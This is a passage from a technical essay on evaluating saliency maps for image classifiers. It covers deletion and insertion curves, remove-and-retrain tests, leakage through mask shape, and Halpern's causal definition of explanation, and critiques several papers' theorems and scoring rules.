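A small area under the deletion curve is good because it means the score fell quickly. The insertion curve starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels in the same order until the picture is complete. A large area under this curve is good.

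Suppose a map ranks the cat's cues in the order ears, nose, tail, paws. Replacing the cues with black in that order gives the scores 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, so the area under the deletion curve is 0.625. Inserting them in the same order into a black picture gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the area under the insertion curve is also 0.625.

Petsiuk and colleagues used blur as the fill for insertion but not for deletion. When an oval patch is restored on a plain background, the classifier may classify it as a balloon. A blurred background makes this less likely because the patch no longer has sharp edges, and it raised the insertion scores of every method they tested. Blur works less well for deletion because a good classifier can infer the missing detail in a small blurred patch from its surroundings and from what remains after blurring.

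As a result, the two scores differ in more than direction. Deletion shows which pixels hurt the classification most when replaced by flat patches, while insertion shows which pixels most help the classifier identify a blurry picture. The fill can also affect which map scores higher, as the cat example shows. With the blur from the earlier table, the ears are visible from the start, so a map that ranks the nose first recovers "cat" immediately and gets an insertion area of 0.875, while a map that ranks the ears first gets 0.625. Starting from black, both maps get 0.625.

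*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for preferring deletion to insertion because deletion starts near the original photograph, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary picture far from it. This is a fair point about the first few steps, but the deletion curve ends on a blank picture, and the area under the curve includes those last steps too.

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) still treat the 2018 convention of zeros for deletion and blur for insertion as the standard, and they follow it. They list random noise as a third option. They also show that the areas under the two curves are exact complements if both use the same fill, but only because their deletion curve removes the least relevant pixels first. Trędowicz and colleagues use grey for both curves, so their scores are not comparable with those of Petsiuk and colleagues.

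Even results for the same method on the same network can vary between papers. On ImageNet and ResNet50, Petsiuk and colleagues reported a deletion area of 0.1076 and an insertion area of 0.7267 for RISE. Xuan and colleagues reported 0.1303 and 0.6932. These differences are several times SUNY's winning margin.

### Masked images are unlike the training data

The distribution-shift objection is that a classifier learns from complete photographs, so its scores on pictures with holes can't be assumed reliable. If the score falls when a region is hidden, the region may have mattered, or the hole itself may have lowered the score.

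Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the pictures was still there, but the original network could not use it.

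They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Removing features in that order quickly lowered the accuracy of a model that had not been retrained, so a completely wrong ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy fell only after all the useless features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

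Jain and colleagues examined which wrong labels a network gives when patches of a photograph are hidden. In one example, a ResNet-50 mislabelled a flatworm as a "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whether they blacked out the most important patches, the least important or a random selection. The black squares make the picture look a bit like a crossword. Across 10,000 photographs, the predictions shifted towards a few such classes, including "maze" and "carton". Once a quarter of the picture was hidden, most of the new labels had little connection to the original ones. Other fills led to similar conclusions.

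The network does classify the masked flatworm as a crossword, but that doesn't prove the hidden patches were the evidence for "flatworm".

The same problem affects explanation methods that hide pixels to find out what matters. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight fill colours and compared the top features for each pair of colours. The explanations agreed little more than random ones would. Removing the top features LIME found for that network also changed the label no more often than removing those it found for a different network, or a random selection, so a removal test can't distinguish a good explanation from a useless one in that setting.

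### Retraining on masked images

Hooker and colleagues responded with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each explanation method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the mean colour. They then trained five new networks from scratch on each version of the dataset. A good ranking should cause a large fall in accuracy, because even a network trained on masked images can't recover the removed information.

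By this measure, three common methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, matched or beat them. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and replacing the rest. All the methods got similar scores, which the researchers took as a sign that choosing pixels to keep is easier than choosing the pixels whose removal lowers accuracy most. They had already found with a random ranking that photographs are redundant, since a random tenth of the pixels was enough for 63.53% accuracy.

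Retraining deals with the unfamiliar pictures, but Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they test is then not the one that produced the explanations. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explanations that compare two classes, concludes that ROAR is more a test of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

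ROAR can give a correct explanation a poor score, as it can with the polar bear classifier that detects only snow. If an explanation correctly marks the snow, ROAR removes the snow from every picture and retrains, and the new network can learn to recognise the bears, so accuracy hardly falls. Hooker and colleagues test several levels of removal because redundant features can delay the fall. This helps if the explanation ranks the bear just after the snow, but not if it correctly ranks the bear last because the original classifier doesn't use it.

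### What the shape of a mask gives away

Retraining creates another problem because the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted early on. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, and the test removes it. The retrained network can still get the answer from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the explanation looks bad.

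They express the problem in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the picture after filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the filled picture gives about the class beyond what the mask gives, and this is what the test should measure. The second is the information the mask gives about the class. The third is the information about the class that the mask would add for someone who already had the filled picture. If the fill is a recognisable constant, anyone can work out the mask from the picture, so the third term is zero and all the mask's information about the class counts towards the result.

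To see how much real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks of CIFAR-10 images, without the pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

This result bears on ROAR's conclusion that some methods are worse than random. A random mask reveals nothing about the class, while a mask from an explanation method can reveal a lot, which keeps the retrained accuracy high and makes the method look worse. The result also adds to the suspicion that the choice of pixels gave the class away when Carter and colleagues obtained near-perfect accuracy by training on 5% of the pixels.

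Rong and colleagues proposed a fill that is harder to recognise. Each hidden pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where hidden pixels are next to each other, the method solves all the equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the exact averages.

One study ranked eight explanation methods under different versions of the test and measured the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means two versions rank the methods in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

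| Versions compared | Constant fill | Neighbour fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first or least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first or least relevant first, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining no longer made much difference, so the resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), omits it. Testing one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 with ROAR. Without retraining, ROAD also tests the original classifier.

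Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage through the mask may explain much of the earlier inconsistency. It can't explain all of it, because the improvement is about as large without retraining, when the network had no chance to learn what the mask shapes mean. In that case, the improvement probably comes from the more natural pictures.

ROAD leaves the model unchanged and fills in hidden pixels from the surrounding ones, which changes what the tests measure. A removal test shows whether a region contains something that can't be inferred from its surroundings. A retention test partly measures how well the picture can be rebuilt from the remaining pixels. This favours scattered pixels, because almost every hidden pixel then has a visible one nearby.

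Trędowicz and colleagues checked this with two control masks. They kept 10% of the pixels, used ROAD's fill for the rest, and measured the class probability on ViT-S/16:

| Pixels kept | Class probability |
|---|---|
| SEAMS | 58.8% |
| Random, scattered | 51.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 28.3% |
| Solid box in the centre | 13.5% |

Random pixels easily beat Integrated Gradients, even though they were chosen without looking at the network or the picture. But on ConvNeXt-Tiny, Integrated Gradients did slightly better, with 47.1% against 43.9%.

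The fill can also reorder the methods. In another experiment, on ViT-B/16, Trędowicz and colleagues removed pixels from least to most relevant and measured the area under the curve, where higher is better:

| Method | Mean-colour fill | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 80.2 |
| DAVE | 61.9 | 76.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.0 | 83.1 |
| Input times gradient | 41.7 | 79.6 |

Integrated Gradients rises from eighth of ten methods to first. Trędowicz and colleagues offer two reasons. Most methods recover the original prediction once enough pixels are visible, so the full curve gives little information about small regions. Some methods also give negative scores to pixels that count against the class, so replacing those pixels removes evidence against it. The advantage of scattered pixels may also contribute, since gradient maps tend to be grainy. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*,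 first released in 2023, reports that both ROAR and ROAD also have a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is.

### Classifiers that cope with missing patches

Vision transformers take a picture as a set of patches, each labelled with its position, and can process an incomplete set. Jain and colleagues therefore left out the hidden patches instead of filling them in.

The transformer tested, ViT-S, usually kept its original label even when large parts of the picture were missing. When the label changed, the new one was usually related to the old one. Removal tests also became informative. LIME's explanation of this ViT-S did better than its explanation of a second ViT-S trained from a different random start, which did better than both an explanation of a ResNet and a random explanation.

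Removing the hidden patches from the input keeps the original model, but it works only for models that accept missing patches, and it can't test regions smaller than a patch. The positions of the remaining patches still reveal the shape of the removed region.

For the ResNet, Jain and colleagues trained a new version with a random half of the patches blacked out. Its labels were much more stable, and LIME's explanation of it did better than the alternatives. As with ROAR, the explanations are of a new network, not the original one. But unlike ROAR's masks, the training masks were random and carried no information about the class, so training did not reward the network for inferring the class from their shape. One training run is also enough to test any number of explanation methods.

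Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested recent transformers with built-in explanations. These models divide an object into parts, such as a bird's wing or head, and report how much evidence each part contributed. When the researchers replaced a part with the mean colour, existing models still assigned it 75% to 95% of its original evidence. Transformers mix information between patches, so evidence assigned to the wing can come from the rest of the bird.

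The figure was 3% in the model they built, which processes each part separately. Nothing outside a part can affect its score, so the 3% must come from the flat patch of colour. This gives a rough idea of how much the fill contributes, at least in that model.

They also ran the existing models on each part separately, leaving out the other patches. Accuracy on a standard collection of bird photographs fell by between 33 and 82 percentage points. Retraining the last layers recovered only some of this loss, but that recovery suggests that leaving out nearly all the patches lowers accuracy partly because the input is unfamiliar to the models.

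### Training for three meanings of "missing"

Bassan and colleagues trained classifiers to output a sufficient region along with each label, and included the masked pictures in training. They trained separate networks for three ways of replacing the hidden pixels: small changes that an adversarial search picks to alter the label (robust), uniformly random values (probabilistic) and black (baseline).

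They compared these networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with three methods that use an ordinary network to search for regions of a picture. Sufficient input subsets comes from Carter and colleagues, and gradient search is based on work by Fong and Vedaldi. The last three columns give the percentage of pictures in which the region kept the label.

| Source of the region | Size (% of image) | Small changes | Random values | Black |
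|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98 | 97.51 | 91.06 | 16.06 |
| Sufficient input subsets | 2.35 | 98.08 | 90.72 | 46.10 |
| Gradient search | 40.36 | 97.56 | 94.11 | 16.72 |
| Trained for small changes | 1.42 | 99.28 | – | – |
| Trained for random values | 0.65 | – | 99.11 | – |
| Trained for black | 23.69 | – | – | 96.52 |

The first three rows show how much the result depends on what replaces the hidden pixels. The regions from Anchors keep the label in nearly every picture when the other pixels change slightly, but in fewer than one in six when the other pixels are black. Each trained network has a score only for the replacement it was trained on, so the table does not show whether any of their regions would keep the label with a different one.

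The network trained for black needs by far the largest regions, and its accuracy falls by 1.26 percentage points, while the other two gain slightly. Bassan and colleagues think that a fixed fill pushes the network towards unfamiliar pictures. Another possible reason for the large regions is that MNIST digits are white on black, so black means "no ink" rather than "unknown". Blacking out the left side of an 8 can leave a 3, so the region has to include enough of the 8 to rule out a 3.

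The smallest regions are harder to interpret. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so 0.65% is about five, which seems too few to identify a handwritten digit among random values. But the same network chooses the pixels and reads them, and training rewards it for giving the same label both times, so it could learn to signal the label through its choice of pixels. Rong and colleagues mention earlier work that found similar leakage in methods trained to produce explanations.

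On ImageNet, Bassan and colleagues tested only the robust version:

| Source of the region | Size (% of image) | Label kept under small changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 20.29 | 88.94 |
| Sufficient input subsets | 0.15 | 77.32 |
| Gradient search | 78.97 | 90.92 |
| Trained for small changes | 0.46 | 80.88 |

The trained network's accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points. It produced a region in about a ten-thousandth of a second, while the other methods took between two and four and a half minutes. Since even an empty region can pass this test, much of the 80.88% may reflect how stable the classifier is rather than what the region contains.

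The fill that requires the largest region varies between datasets. Bassan and colleagues also trained language models to classify film reviews, where a fixed fill required 28.96% of the text and random words required 49.7%, the reverse of the order on MNIST. The fixed fill was a special mask symbol, which the underlying language model had learned to treat as a missing word during its original training.

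## Halpern's definition of explanation and its changes for image classifiers

A region can pass a test with one fill and fail it with another, because each fill produces a different picture. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern deals with this by defining an explanation relative to a stated set of contexts, each a possible state of the image. His definition has a sufficiency clause and a necessity clause, and comes from a general theory of causation set out in his 2016 book *Actual Causality*. Researchers have since adapted the definition to image classifiers, and their changes affect which regions count as explanations.

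### Causes and explanations

Halpern defines causes first. Take a context u in which the features in S have the values s and the classifier's output is y. S is an actual cause of y in u if it meets two conditions:

- The output changes for some other values of S, possibly with some of the remaining features held at the values they have in u.
- No smaller set inside S meets the first condition.

If nothing else has to be held fixed, S is a but-for cause, meaning that the output would have been different without those values. Holding other features fixed matters only when changing S would also change them. Changing one pixel of an image file doesn't change the others, so the actual causes are the but-for causes. In the cat photograph, they are {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}, the same as the contrastive sets.

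Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, restate the definition of explanation. Let K be the set of contexts, and let f(u; S = s) be the output when we set S to s in context u and leave the rest alone. Then S = s explains y relative to K if it satisfies four clauses:

- **Sufficiency:** f(u; S = s) = y for every u in K.
- **Necessity:** in every u in K where S has the values s and the output is y, at least one member of S belongs to an actual cause of y.
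- **Minimality:** no smaller set inside S satisfies both clauses above.
- **Possibility:** S has the values s and the output is y in at least one u in K.

For the cat, let K contain all sixteen combinations of visible and hidden cues. The ears and nose, {A, B}, satisfy the sufficiency clause because they produce "cat" whatever happens to the tail and paws. To check the necessity clause, we go through the four contexts in which the ears and nose are both visible:

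| Tail | Paws | Actual causes of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C}, {B, D} |
| visible | hidden | {A}, {B} |
| hidden | visible | {A}, {B} |
| hidden | hidden | {A}, {B} |

Every row has a cause that includes the ears or the nose. Neither cue is sufficient alone, so {A, B} is minimal and counts as an explanation. The only other explanation is {C, D}.

This necessity clause is much weaker than the removal test. Hiding the ears and nose in the original photograph does not change the label, but the clause still holds because the ears belong to {A, C}, a cause that lies partly outside the explanation.

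The necessity clause matters most when K is small. If K contains only the original photograph, every set is sufficient, including the empty one, because all the features already have their original values. Without the clause, the empty set would be the only explanation. The clause makes each single cue an explanation and rules out a patch of wallpaper, which isn't part of any cause.

K also affects what is minimal. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the definitions with a dry forest, three arsonists and three contexts. In two of the contexts, one match is enough to burn the forest down, and arsonists 1 and 2 each drop one. In the third, it takes two matches, and arsonists 1 and 3 each drop one. Chockler and Halpern conclude that the matches of arsonists 1 and 2 together are a sufficient cause of the fire in the first two contexts. But the pair is not minimal, because arsonist 1's match is enough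 by itself in all three contexts, with arsonist 3 supplying the other match where two are needed. The pair would be minimal if K also included a context that needed two matches and in which nobody dropped any.

### The version of Mothilal and colleagues

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) used Halpern's framework to connect two kinds of explanation that researchers had mostly studied separately. Attribution methods, such as LIME and SHAP (which estimates Shapley values), give each feature a score. Counterfactual methods look for a small change to the input that changes the output. Mothilal and colleagues argued that attribution methods mainly concern sufficiency and counterfactual methods mainly concern necessity. Their experiments used tabular data about borrowers, workers and hospital patients, not images.

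Their "ideal model explanation" requires S to be sufficient in every context. In every context where S has its original values and the output is y, some subset of S must be an actual cause. No smaller set may satisfy these conditions. They expected few real models to have such clean explanations, so they also defined two degrees:

α = Pr(S is a cause of y | S has the values s and the output is y)

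β = Pr(the output is y | we set S to s)

To estimate these, they considered only but-for causes and used existing programs to search for counterfactuals:

necessity = distinct counterfactuals found by changing only S ÷ number requested

sufficiency = share found when every feature may change − share found when S stays fixed

The ears and nose have a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1 for the original cat photograph when one counterfactual is requested. These values agree with the results of the removal and retention tests.

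Mothilal and colleagues applied these measures to the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest. On German-Credit, a dataset with 20 features, none of the top three had a necessity above 50%, and many scores were below 30%. The other 17 features reached almost 100%, but the comparison is uneven because all 17 could change together, while the top three were tested one at a time. When the top three could also change together, their necessity rose but still fell short of 100% when more than one counterfactual was requested. Sufficiency was near zero on two of the three main datasets because the programs could nearly always find a counterfactual with the top feature held fixed.

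The two measures also depend on how the program searches for counterfactuals. A yes-or-no feature has only one alternative value, so changing it alone can produce only one counterfactual. If the program is asked for eight, the feature's necessity cannot exceed 1/8, even if that change always reverses the decision. Sufficiency, by contrast, can be too high, because a failed search counts as evidence that the feature is sufficient. On the LendingClub loan data, one program had difficulty finding several different counterfactuals, and Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that this raised the sufficiency scores.

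Their main finding, that highly ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient, is therefore about single features and but-for causes. The cat's ears would score zero on both measures, although they are part of an actual cause and of one of Halpern's explanations.

### A stronger clause and a different set of explanations

Chockler and Halpern identify three differences between this version and Halpern's:

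| | Halpern | Mothilal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity clause | a member of S belongs to an actual cause | a subset of S is itself an actual cause |
| Features held fixed when testing a cause | stay at their actual values | may take other values |
| Contexts | any chosen set K | all possible contexts |

The change to the necessity clause has the largest effect. It makes the clause stronger, because if a subset of S is a cause, each member of that subset belongs to a cause. But a member of S can belong to a cause that also includes features outside S, so the reverse does not follow.

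The counterexample is an election with three voters, A, B and C, in which a candidate needs only one vote to win. Under Halpern's definition, A's vote is an explanation of the win because it is sufficient in every context and always belongs to a cause. For example, if A and C voted for the candidate and B abstained, the cause is {A, C}, because both votes must change for the candidate to lose.

Under the changed clause, A's vote alone does not qualify, because no subset of {A} is a cause in that context. Neither does {A, B}, because when all three vote for the candidate, the only cause is {A, B, C}. The only explanation is therefore all three votes together, which Chockler and Halpern say does not match intuition.

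The cat example works the same way. {A, B} fails the changed clause in the first row of the earlier table, where every cause includes the tail or the paws. Adding the tail fixes this, because the set then contains the cause {A, C}. The explanations under the changed clause are the four sets of three cues, which are the same sets that pass both the retention and removal tests.

Chockler and Halpern give an example in which a cat image has three explanations: ears and nose, tail and hind paws, and front paws and fur. They state that only the conjunction of all three is an explanation under the changed definition. If each pair can produce the label on its own, as in the toy classifier, this overstates the difference. Four cues then satisfy the changed definition, one complete pair plus one cue from each of the other two, so the set of all six is not minimal.

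These results depend on the definition of "minimal". Mothilal and colleagues require that no smaller set satisfy all the other conditions. The voting example uses this rule, so {A} does not prevent {A, B, C} from being minimal, because {A} fails the necessity clause. Chockler and Halpern's Theorem 2, which is meant to show that the changed conditions imply Halpern's, uses a different rule, under which no smaller set may be sufficient to the required degree. Under that rule, {A, B, C} is not minimal because {A} is already sufficient, and the election has no full explanation.

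The theorem therefore does not show that every explanation under the changed definition is also one under Halpern's. In the election, Halpern's explanations are the three single votes, but the only explanation under the changed definition is the set of all three. A stronger clause can rule out small sets, which lets larger ones count as minimal.

The theorem is more useful for partial explanations, which only have to reach stated values of α and β. In Halpern's version, α is the share of relevant contexts in which some member of S belongs to a cause. The theorem uses the share in which changing S alone can change the output. With all sixteen combinations of the cat's cues equally likely, the values are:

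| Set | α, member of a cause | α, change S alone | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 4/5 | 3/5 | 5/8 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| {A, C} | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| {A, B, C} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The value in the third column is never higher than the value in the second, so measuring the stronger property gives a lower bound on Halpern's α.

As printed, Mothilal and colleagues' definition of a cause lets us change other features to values they don't have. In the election where A and C voted, we could suppose that C had abstained, and A's vote would then decide the result. Read literally, the definition makes {A} a cause and an explanation, and {A, B} an explanation of the cat, as in Halpern's version. The counterexamples apply only when the causes are but-for causes, which Mothilal and colleagues used in their measures. Chockler and Halpern make little of the wording because it seems to them to be an oversight.

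### When the necessity clause is redundant

Chockler and Halpern also prove that, under certain conditions, the necessity clause follows from sufficiency. Their Theorem 1 has five premises, which are easiest to state for a set of pixels:

- Changing some of the pixels leaves the others as they are.
- Every combination of pixel values occurs in some context.
- The pixels include everything that directly affects the output.
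- Some combination of pixel values gives a different output.
- S contains only these pixels.

In that case, if a minimal set S guarantees the output in every context, some member of S belongs to an actual cause. To prove this, let Y be a smallest set of pixels in the original image whose values can be altered to change the output. Y must include a pixel from S, because otherwise S would keep its original values and guarantee the original output. Altering only some of the pixels in Y would not change the output, so Y is a but-for cause and therefore an actual cause.

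The first premise is essential. Suppose A always copies B, and the outcome occurs when either is true. Setting A to true guarantees the outcome, so A is sufficient. But when both are true, A is not part of any cause, so it fails the necessity clause. Changing A alone leaves B true, and the outcome still occurs. Changing B also changes A and prevents the outcome, so B is a cause by itself.

Chockler and Halpern add that the clause can be dropped from the definition of explanation whenever the premises hold. This is safe if K contains every context, but not if K contains only the original photograph, because the clause is then needed to rule out the empty set.

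The theorem has no obvious counterpart for partial explanations, as another of their examples shows. An image has one special pixel and 2n others, and each pixel is 0 or 1. If the special pixel is 0, the classifier outputs 0 when the number of zeros among the others is even. If the special pixel is 1, the classifier outputs 0 when that number is even and greater than zero. The number of zeros among the others is even with probability 0.9. Setting the special pixel to 0 therefore gives the output 0 with probability 0.9, which is slightly higher than the probability without setting it. But the pixel belongs to a cause only if all the others are 1. With ten other pixels, and all the even patterns equally likely, this happens in one of the 512 relevant images. The pixel's β is 0.9, but its α is about 0.002.

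Chockler and Halpern admit that this example is "somewhat contrived" and doubt that there are many interesting ones when the pixels really are independent. They also say that the simplification made by Mothilal and colleagues does much to clarify the notions of explanation in the literature, and that the experimental results still apply essentially unchanged. They expect more serious problems when pixels affect one another. In one of their examples, switching on one pixel switches off a second, and the output is "active" if either is on. If the first pixel is on, switching it off lets the second come on and the output stays active, so the first is not a but-for cause. It is still an actual cause, because the output changes if we switch it off while holding the second pixel off, as it actually was.

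Researchers disagree about whether real images have such dependencies, even in papers that share an author. Chockler and Halpern write that independence is not true in general, since pixels showing a cat's ear should have pixels showing an eye below them. Chockler and colleagues reply, in effect, that these are correlations in the data, and that covering an ear does not alter the pixels of the eye. They are right about masking tests, which change only the image file. But the correlations still affect which contexts are likely, and therefore α and β.

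The choice of contexts matters especially for explaining why a classifier found nothing. Suppose a scan classifier outputs "no tumour" for almost everyone. A single pixel can then be a partial explanation with high α and β, because nearly every scan with that pixel value gets the label, and changing the pixel along with others could produce a tumour. Chockler and Halpern propose drawing the contexts from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring α and β very close to 1. An explanation must then rule out a tumour at all the likely sites. It might be a grid of small dark patches, too close together for the smallest recognisable tumour to fit between them. The stronger clause helps here because it would give the single pixel a low α even without these restrictions, as changing one pixel alone would rarely produce a tumour.

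### Definitions that cover many maskings

Chockler and Halpern suggest that the regions existing saliency tools find match Halpern's definition if K consists of the photograph and all its partial coverings. This is true for the cat classifier but not for real classifiers in general. The tools usually test a region on one background, and the ladybug photograph shows that a region can pass that test but fail when a few more pixels are visible.

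Kelly and Chockler recognise this problem and consider conditions stronger than the single-context explanation. One requires a region to keep the label in every partial masking of the photograph. Their "multi-context" version requires the region to keep the label in every context in a set K, which may include pictures with different fills or with another photograph in the background.

They prove that the multi-context version is the same as the abductive explanation from logic if K contains all possible contexts, which follows almost directly from the two definitions. They also state that the multi-context version is equivalent to Halpern's explanation. This is true if K contains all the partial maskings and the fully hidden image gets a different label, because Theorem 1 then makes the necessity clause redundant. It isn't true for every K. For example, it fails when K contains only the original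 photograph.

### Changes of name and a faulty lemma

The paper first appeared in July 2025 under another title, *Causal Identification of Sufficient, Contrastive and Complete Feature Sets in Image Classification*. In the later title, "contrastive" became "necessary". "Complete" stayed, but its meaning changed:

| Region | July 2025 name | Later name |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the label alone, and loses it when hidden | sufficient-contrastive, or just contrastive | complete |
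| Also has the same confidence as the original image | complete | 1-complete |

In one sentence about the experiments, "contrast explanation" became "δ-complete explanation", while the rest of the claim stayed the same. Comparing the "complete" regions in the two versions would therefore mean comparing different things. Readers could also mistake "1-complete" for δ-complete with δ set to 1, but δ sets a minimum confidence, whereas 1-complete requires the original confidence exactly. For example, the washbasin's complete explanation scores higher than the whole image, so it reaches the minimum for δ = 1 without being 1-complete.

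The word "contrastive" already had a broader meaning in logic, which was a good reason to stop using it for the removal test. Kelly and Chockler now use it only in the broader sense.

The revision also introduced the false lemma that equates contrastive explanations with single-context sufficient ones. The lemma in the first version states only that contrastive explanations are equivalent to actual causes in the same setting, which is true for independent pixels.

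The proof goes wrong by switching contexts. To show that a sufficient region is an actual cause, it assumes that the region is visible and the label is present, as in the original photograph. It then uses the retention test, which starts from the fully hidden image, where the region is not visible. Chockler and colleagues avoid this mistake by using the fully hidden image throughout, and they also require that the classifier give that image a different label from the original photograph.

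The later version also corrects a claim about how hard it is to check an explanation. The first version places the problem of recognising a contrastive explanation in the class DP, which combines one problem in NP with one in co-NP. The later version classifies the corresponding problems as co-NP-complete. Chockler and colleagues explain that the results differ because Halpern's DP result relies on variables that affect one another, and the problem is easier when the variables are independent.

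For multi-context explanations, the new proof works only if K is short enough to check one context at a time. The proof assumes we can quickly confirm that a smaller region is sufficient, which would show that the larger one isn't minimal. If K contains every possible masking, confirming sufficiency is itself a hard problem.

### What the program tests

The program that produces the regions does much less than the definitions require. It is based on ReX, which ranks parts of a picture by their "responsibility" for the label. Chockler and colleagues define the responsibility of a feature as 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it. Their algorithm for computing it uses a different quantity, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other parts that must be hidden, without changing the label, before also hiding this part changes the label.

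| Rule, with every part visible | Responsibility of A by the definition | By the algorithm as described |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/2 | 1 |
| A or B | 1 | 1/2 |
| (A and B) or (C and D) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The definition and the algorithm give the same values for the cat but reversed values for the simpler rules. The definition gives the highest value to a part that is sufficient alone, while the algorithm gives it to a part whose removal alone loses the label. A worked example in the same paper assigns 0.5 to each of two parts that are needed together, as the definition does, so the released tool may not follow the printed description of the algorithm.

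ReX can return a region that is not minimal even when the responsibilities are correct. All four of the cat's cues have responsibility 1/2, so their order in the ranking is arbitrary. ReX adds them to a blank picture one by one until the classifier gives the original label again. If the ears come first and the nose second, the region is {A, B}, which is minimal. If the tail comes second instead, neither route is complete until a third cue is added, so the region has three cues. Only a third of the possible orders give a minimal region. Chockler and colleagues also do not aim to check several contexts, and they describe Halpern's definition over a set of contexts as "not suitable for our purposes".

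The program that Kelly and Chockler use to find complete explanations makes two series of pictures, one by adding ranked pixels to a blank image and the other by removing them from the photograph. They call the two series sets of contexts, and each can contain 50,176 pictures. Because every picture in a series has a different set of selected pixels, the program tests up to 50,176 regions once each on a blank background, and stops at the first that passes both tests. It does not test the same region in many contexts, which the multi-context definition requires.

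To confirm that {A, B} keeps the label "cat" in every partial masking, we would need four pictures: the pair alone, with the tail, with the paws, and with both. A series that adds the tail before the paws never includes the picture with the paws but not the tail, even if it continues until both are added. For a typical ReX region of 2,173 pixels, the full check would require 2^48,003 pictures.

The experiments also use only one fill value, 0. For an image of n pixels and a region of m pixels, the table compares what the definitions require with what the program tests.

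| Claim about the region | Pictures needed | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the label when all else is hidden | 1 | yes |
| Loses the label when hidden | 1 | yes |
| Keeps the label in every partial masking | 2^(n − m) | no |
| Keeps the label with other fills | at least one per fill | no |
| Contains no smaller region that passes | up to 2^m − 1 | no |

Kelly and Chockler write that causal explanations have all the formal properties of logic-based ones and can also be computed efficiently for image classifiers. The formal properties hold for the multi-context definition over all contexts, but the regions that are quick to compute are those that pass on one background. A region from the program is therefore not guaranteed to have the properties in the last three rows, which need to be checked separately.

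Random sampling could provide part of that check. If a region kept its label in all 300 of a random sample of partial maskings, we could be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of all such maskings, which would be an estimate of Halpern's β. But the sample would probably miss the ladybug's failure, because a random masking leaves about half of the other pixels visible, while the ladybug loses its label when only ten or twenty extra pixels appear.

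## Scores that reward something other than the claimed property

The program Kelly and Chockler use tests fewer conditions than their definitions contain, but it does hide or keep the selected pixels and check the classifier's label. Several common evaluation scores depart further from the property they are meant to measure. Their designers changed the test to avoid a technical problem or to get a single number, so a map can score well without having the property.

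### A rectangle around the region

Dabkowski and Gal want a map to mark the smallest region that is enough for a confident classification. Masking gave them trouble, because a mask can add faint patterns that people barely notice but that change the classifier's output. In one of their examples, such a mask stops a network from recognising a tabby cat. To avoid this, they score a crop. They find the tightest rectangle that contains the whole marked region, cut it out, stretch it to the size the network accepts and compute

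log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Here a is the rectangle's share of the picture and p is the probability of the class being explained. Lower scores are better. The floor of 0.05 keeps the score stable for very small crops.

They call this "almost a direct translation" of their definition, but the rectangle also contains everything between the marked pixels. Suppose a box around a cat's face covers 20% of a photograph, and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for both the crop and the full photograph.

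| Marked region | Label from the marked pixels alone | Area of crop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The face, outlined exactly | cat | 0.20 | −1.50 |
| Four dots of wallpaper at the corners of the box | not cat | 0.20 | −1.50 |
| The face, plus a dot in each corner of the photograph | cat | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The wallpaper dots contain no part of the cat, yet they score as well as the exact outline because the crop includes the face. The last region is sufficient and only four dots larger than the face, but it scores no better than a map that marks the whole photograph. The scattered pixels that Carter and colleagues found to be sufficient would probably score just as badly.

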